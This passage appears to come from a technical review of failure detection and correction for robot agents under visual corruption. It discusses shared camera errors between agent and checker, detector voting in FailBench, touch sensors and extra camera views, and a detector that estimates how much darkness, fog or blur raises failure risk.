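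Even fewer studies seem to test correction itself under visual corruption. Ao and colleagues' test with cropped images doesn't isolate the effect of correction, because they report no noisy run without replanning.

### Does the checker repeat the camera's mistake?

A checker that uses the agent's camera can make the same mistakes as the agent. If dim light makes a green apple look like a pear, the agent leaves it on the counter, and the checker also reports that there is no apple to fetch.

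Suppose 30 of every 100 actions fail, as before, but 15 of these failures come from a misreading that the checker shares and every retry repeats. For the other 85 actions, the checker has the same error rates as in the original example and retries are independent. Success then rises from 70% to 78.6% instead of 84.7%.

Asking more models about the same images helps only a little. In FailBench, a majority vote among the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, versus 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. All three seem to have misjudged the same 134 attempts. If their errors were independent, detectors with their accuracy would all be wrong on only about 40. Some recordings probably don't show the outcome clearly enough for any of them to judge it.

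Evidence from sources other than the camera should be more useful. AsgardBench's success signal is one example, but a physical robot would need a sensor to produce it. Touch seems well suited to assembly, where images work worst, because a force sensor can detect a peg pressing against the rim of a hole. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the detectors only images and instructions, so they didn't measure this benefit.

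A second camera doesn't always help. Grislain and colleagues' detector was 90% accurate with one outside view and 88% with an added view from the robot. Their images were clean, and one view may have been enough to show that the robot was doing the wrong task. A second view should matter more when the arm hides the mug or dirt covers one lens.

Detecting failures more reliably still doesn't make the next attempt more likely to succeed. If a touch sensor revealed the 15 failures that the camera misses in the example above, success would stay at 78.6%, because each retry would rely on the same misreading and fail again. To succeed, the agent has to change what it sees, for instance by moving closer or turning on a light.

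Sobolewski and colleagues designed their detector to help with that choice. It estimates how much the risk of failure would fall if a particular corruption were gone. When a physical arm had to put a cube in a bowl, near-darkness raised its failure rate by 96 percentage points, fog by 56, blur by 24 and an irrelevant object by 4. The detector's estimates were within 3 points of these figures. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the irrelevant object's responsibility at 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above its measured effect of 0.04. In simulated tests, the stronger VLMs could usually tell which corruptions were present but were much worse at judging which ones affected the robot's performance.

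In one run on the physical arm, the predicted risk approached 100% in near-darkness. After the lighting was corrected, the risk fell and the robot completed the task. This shows how correction could work under visual noise, but it is only one run, and Sobolewski and colleagues leave automatic recovery to future work.

Fixing one problem may also have little effect while another remains. In simulation, OpenVLA nearly always failed when the scene was dark and the camera had moved. The detector estimated that better lighting alone would lower the risk of failure by 4 points, restoring the camera's position alone by 19, and doing both by 86. An agent that turned on the light, failed again and concluded that lighting didn't matter would have ruled out one of the two changes it needed.
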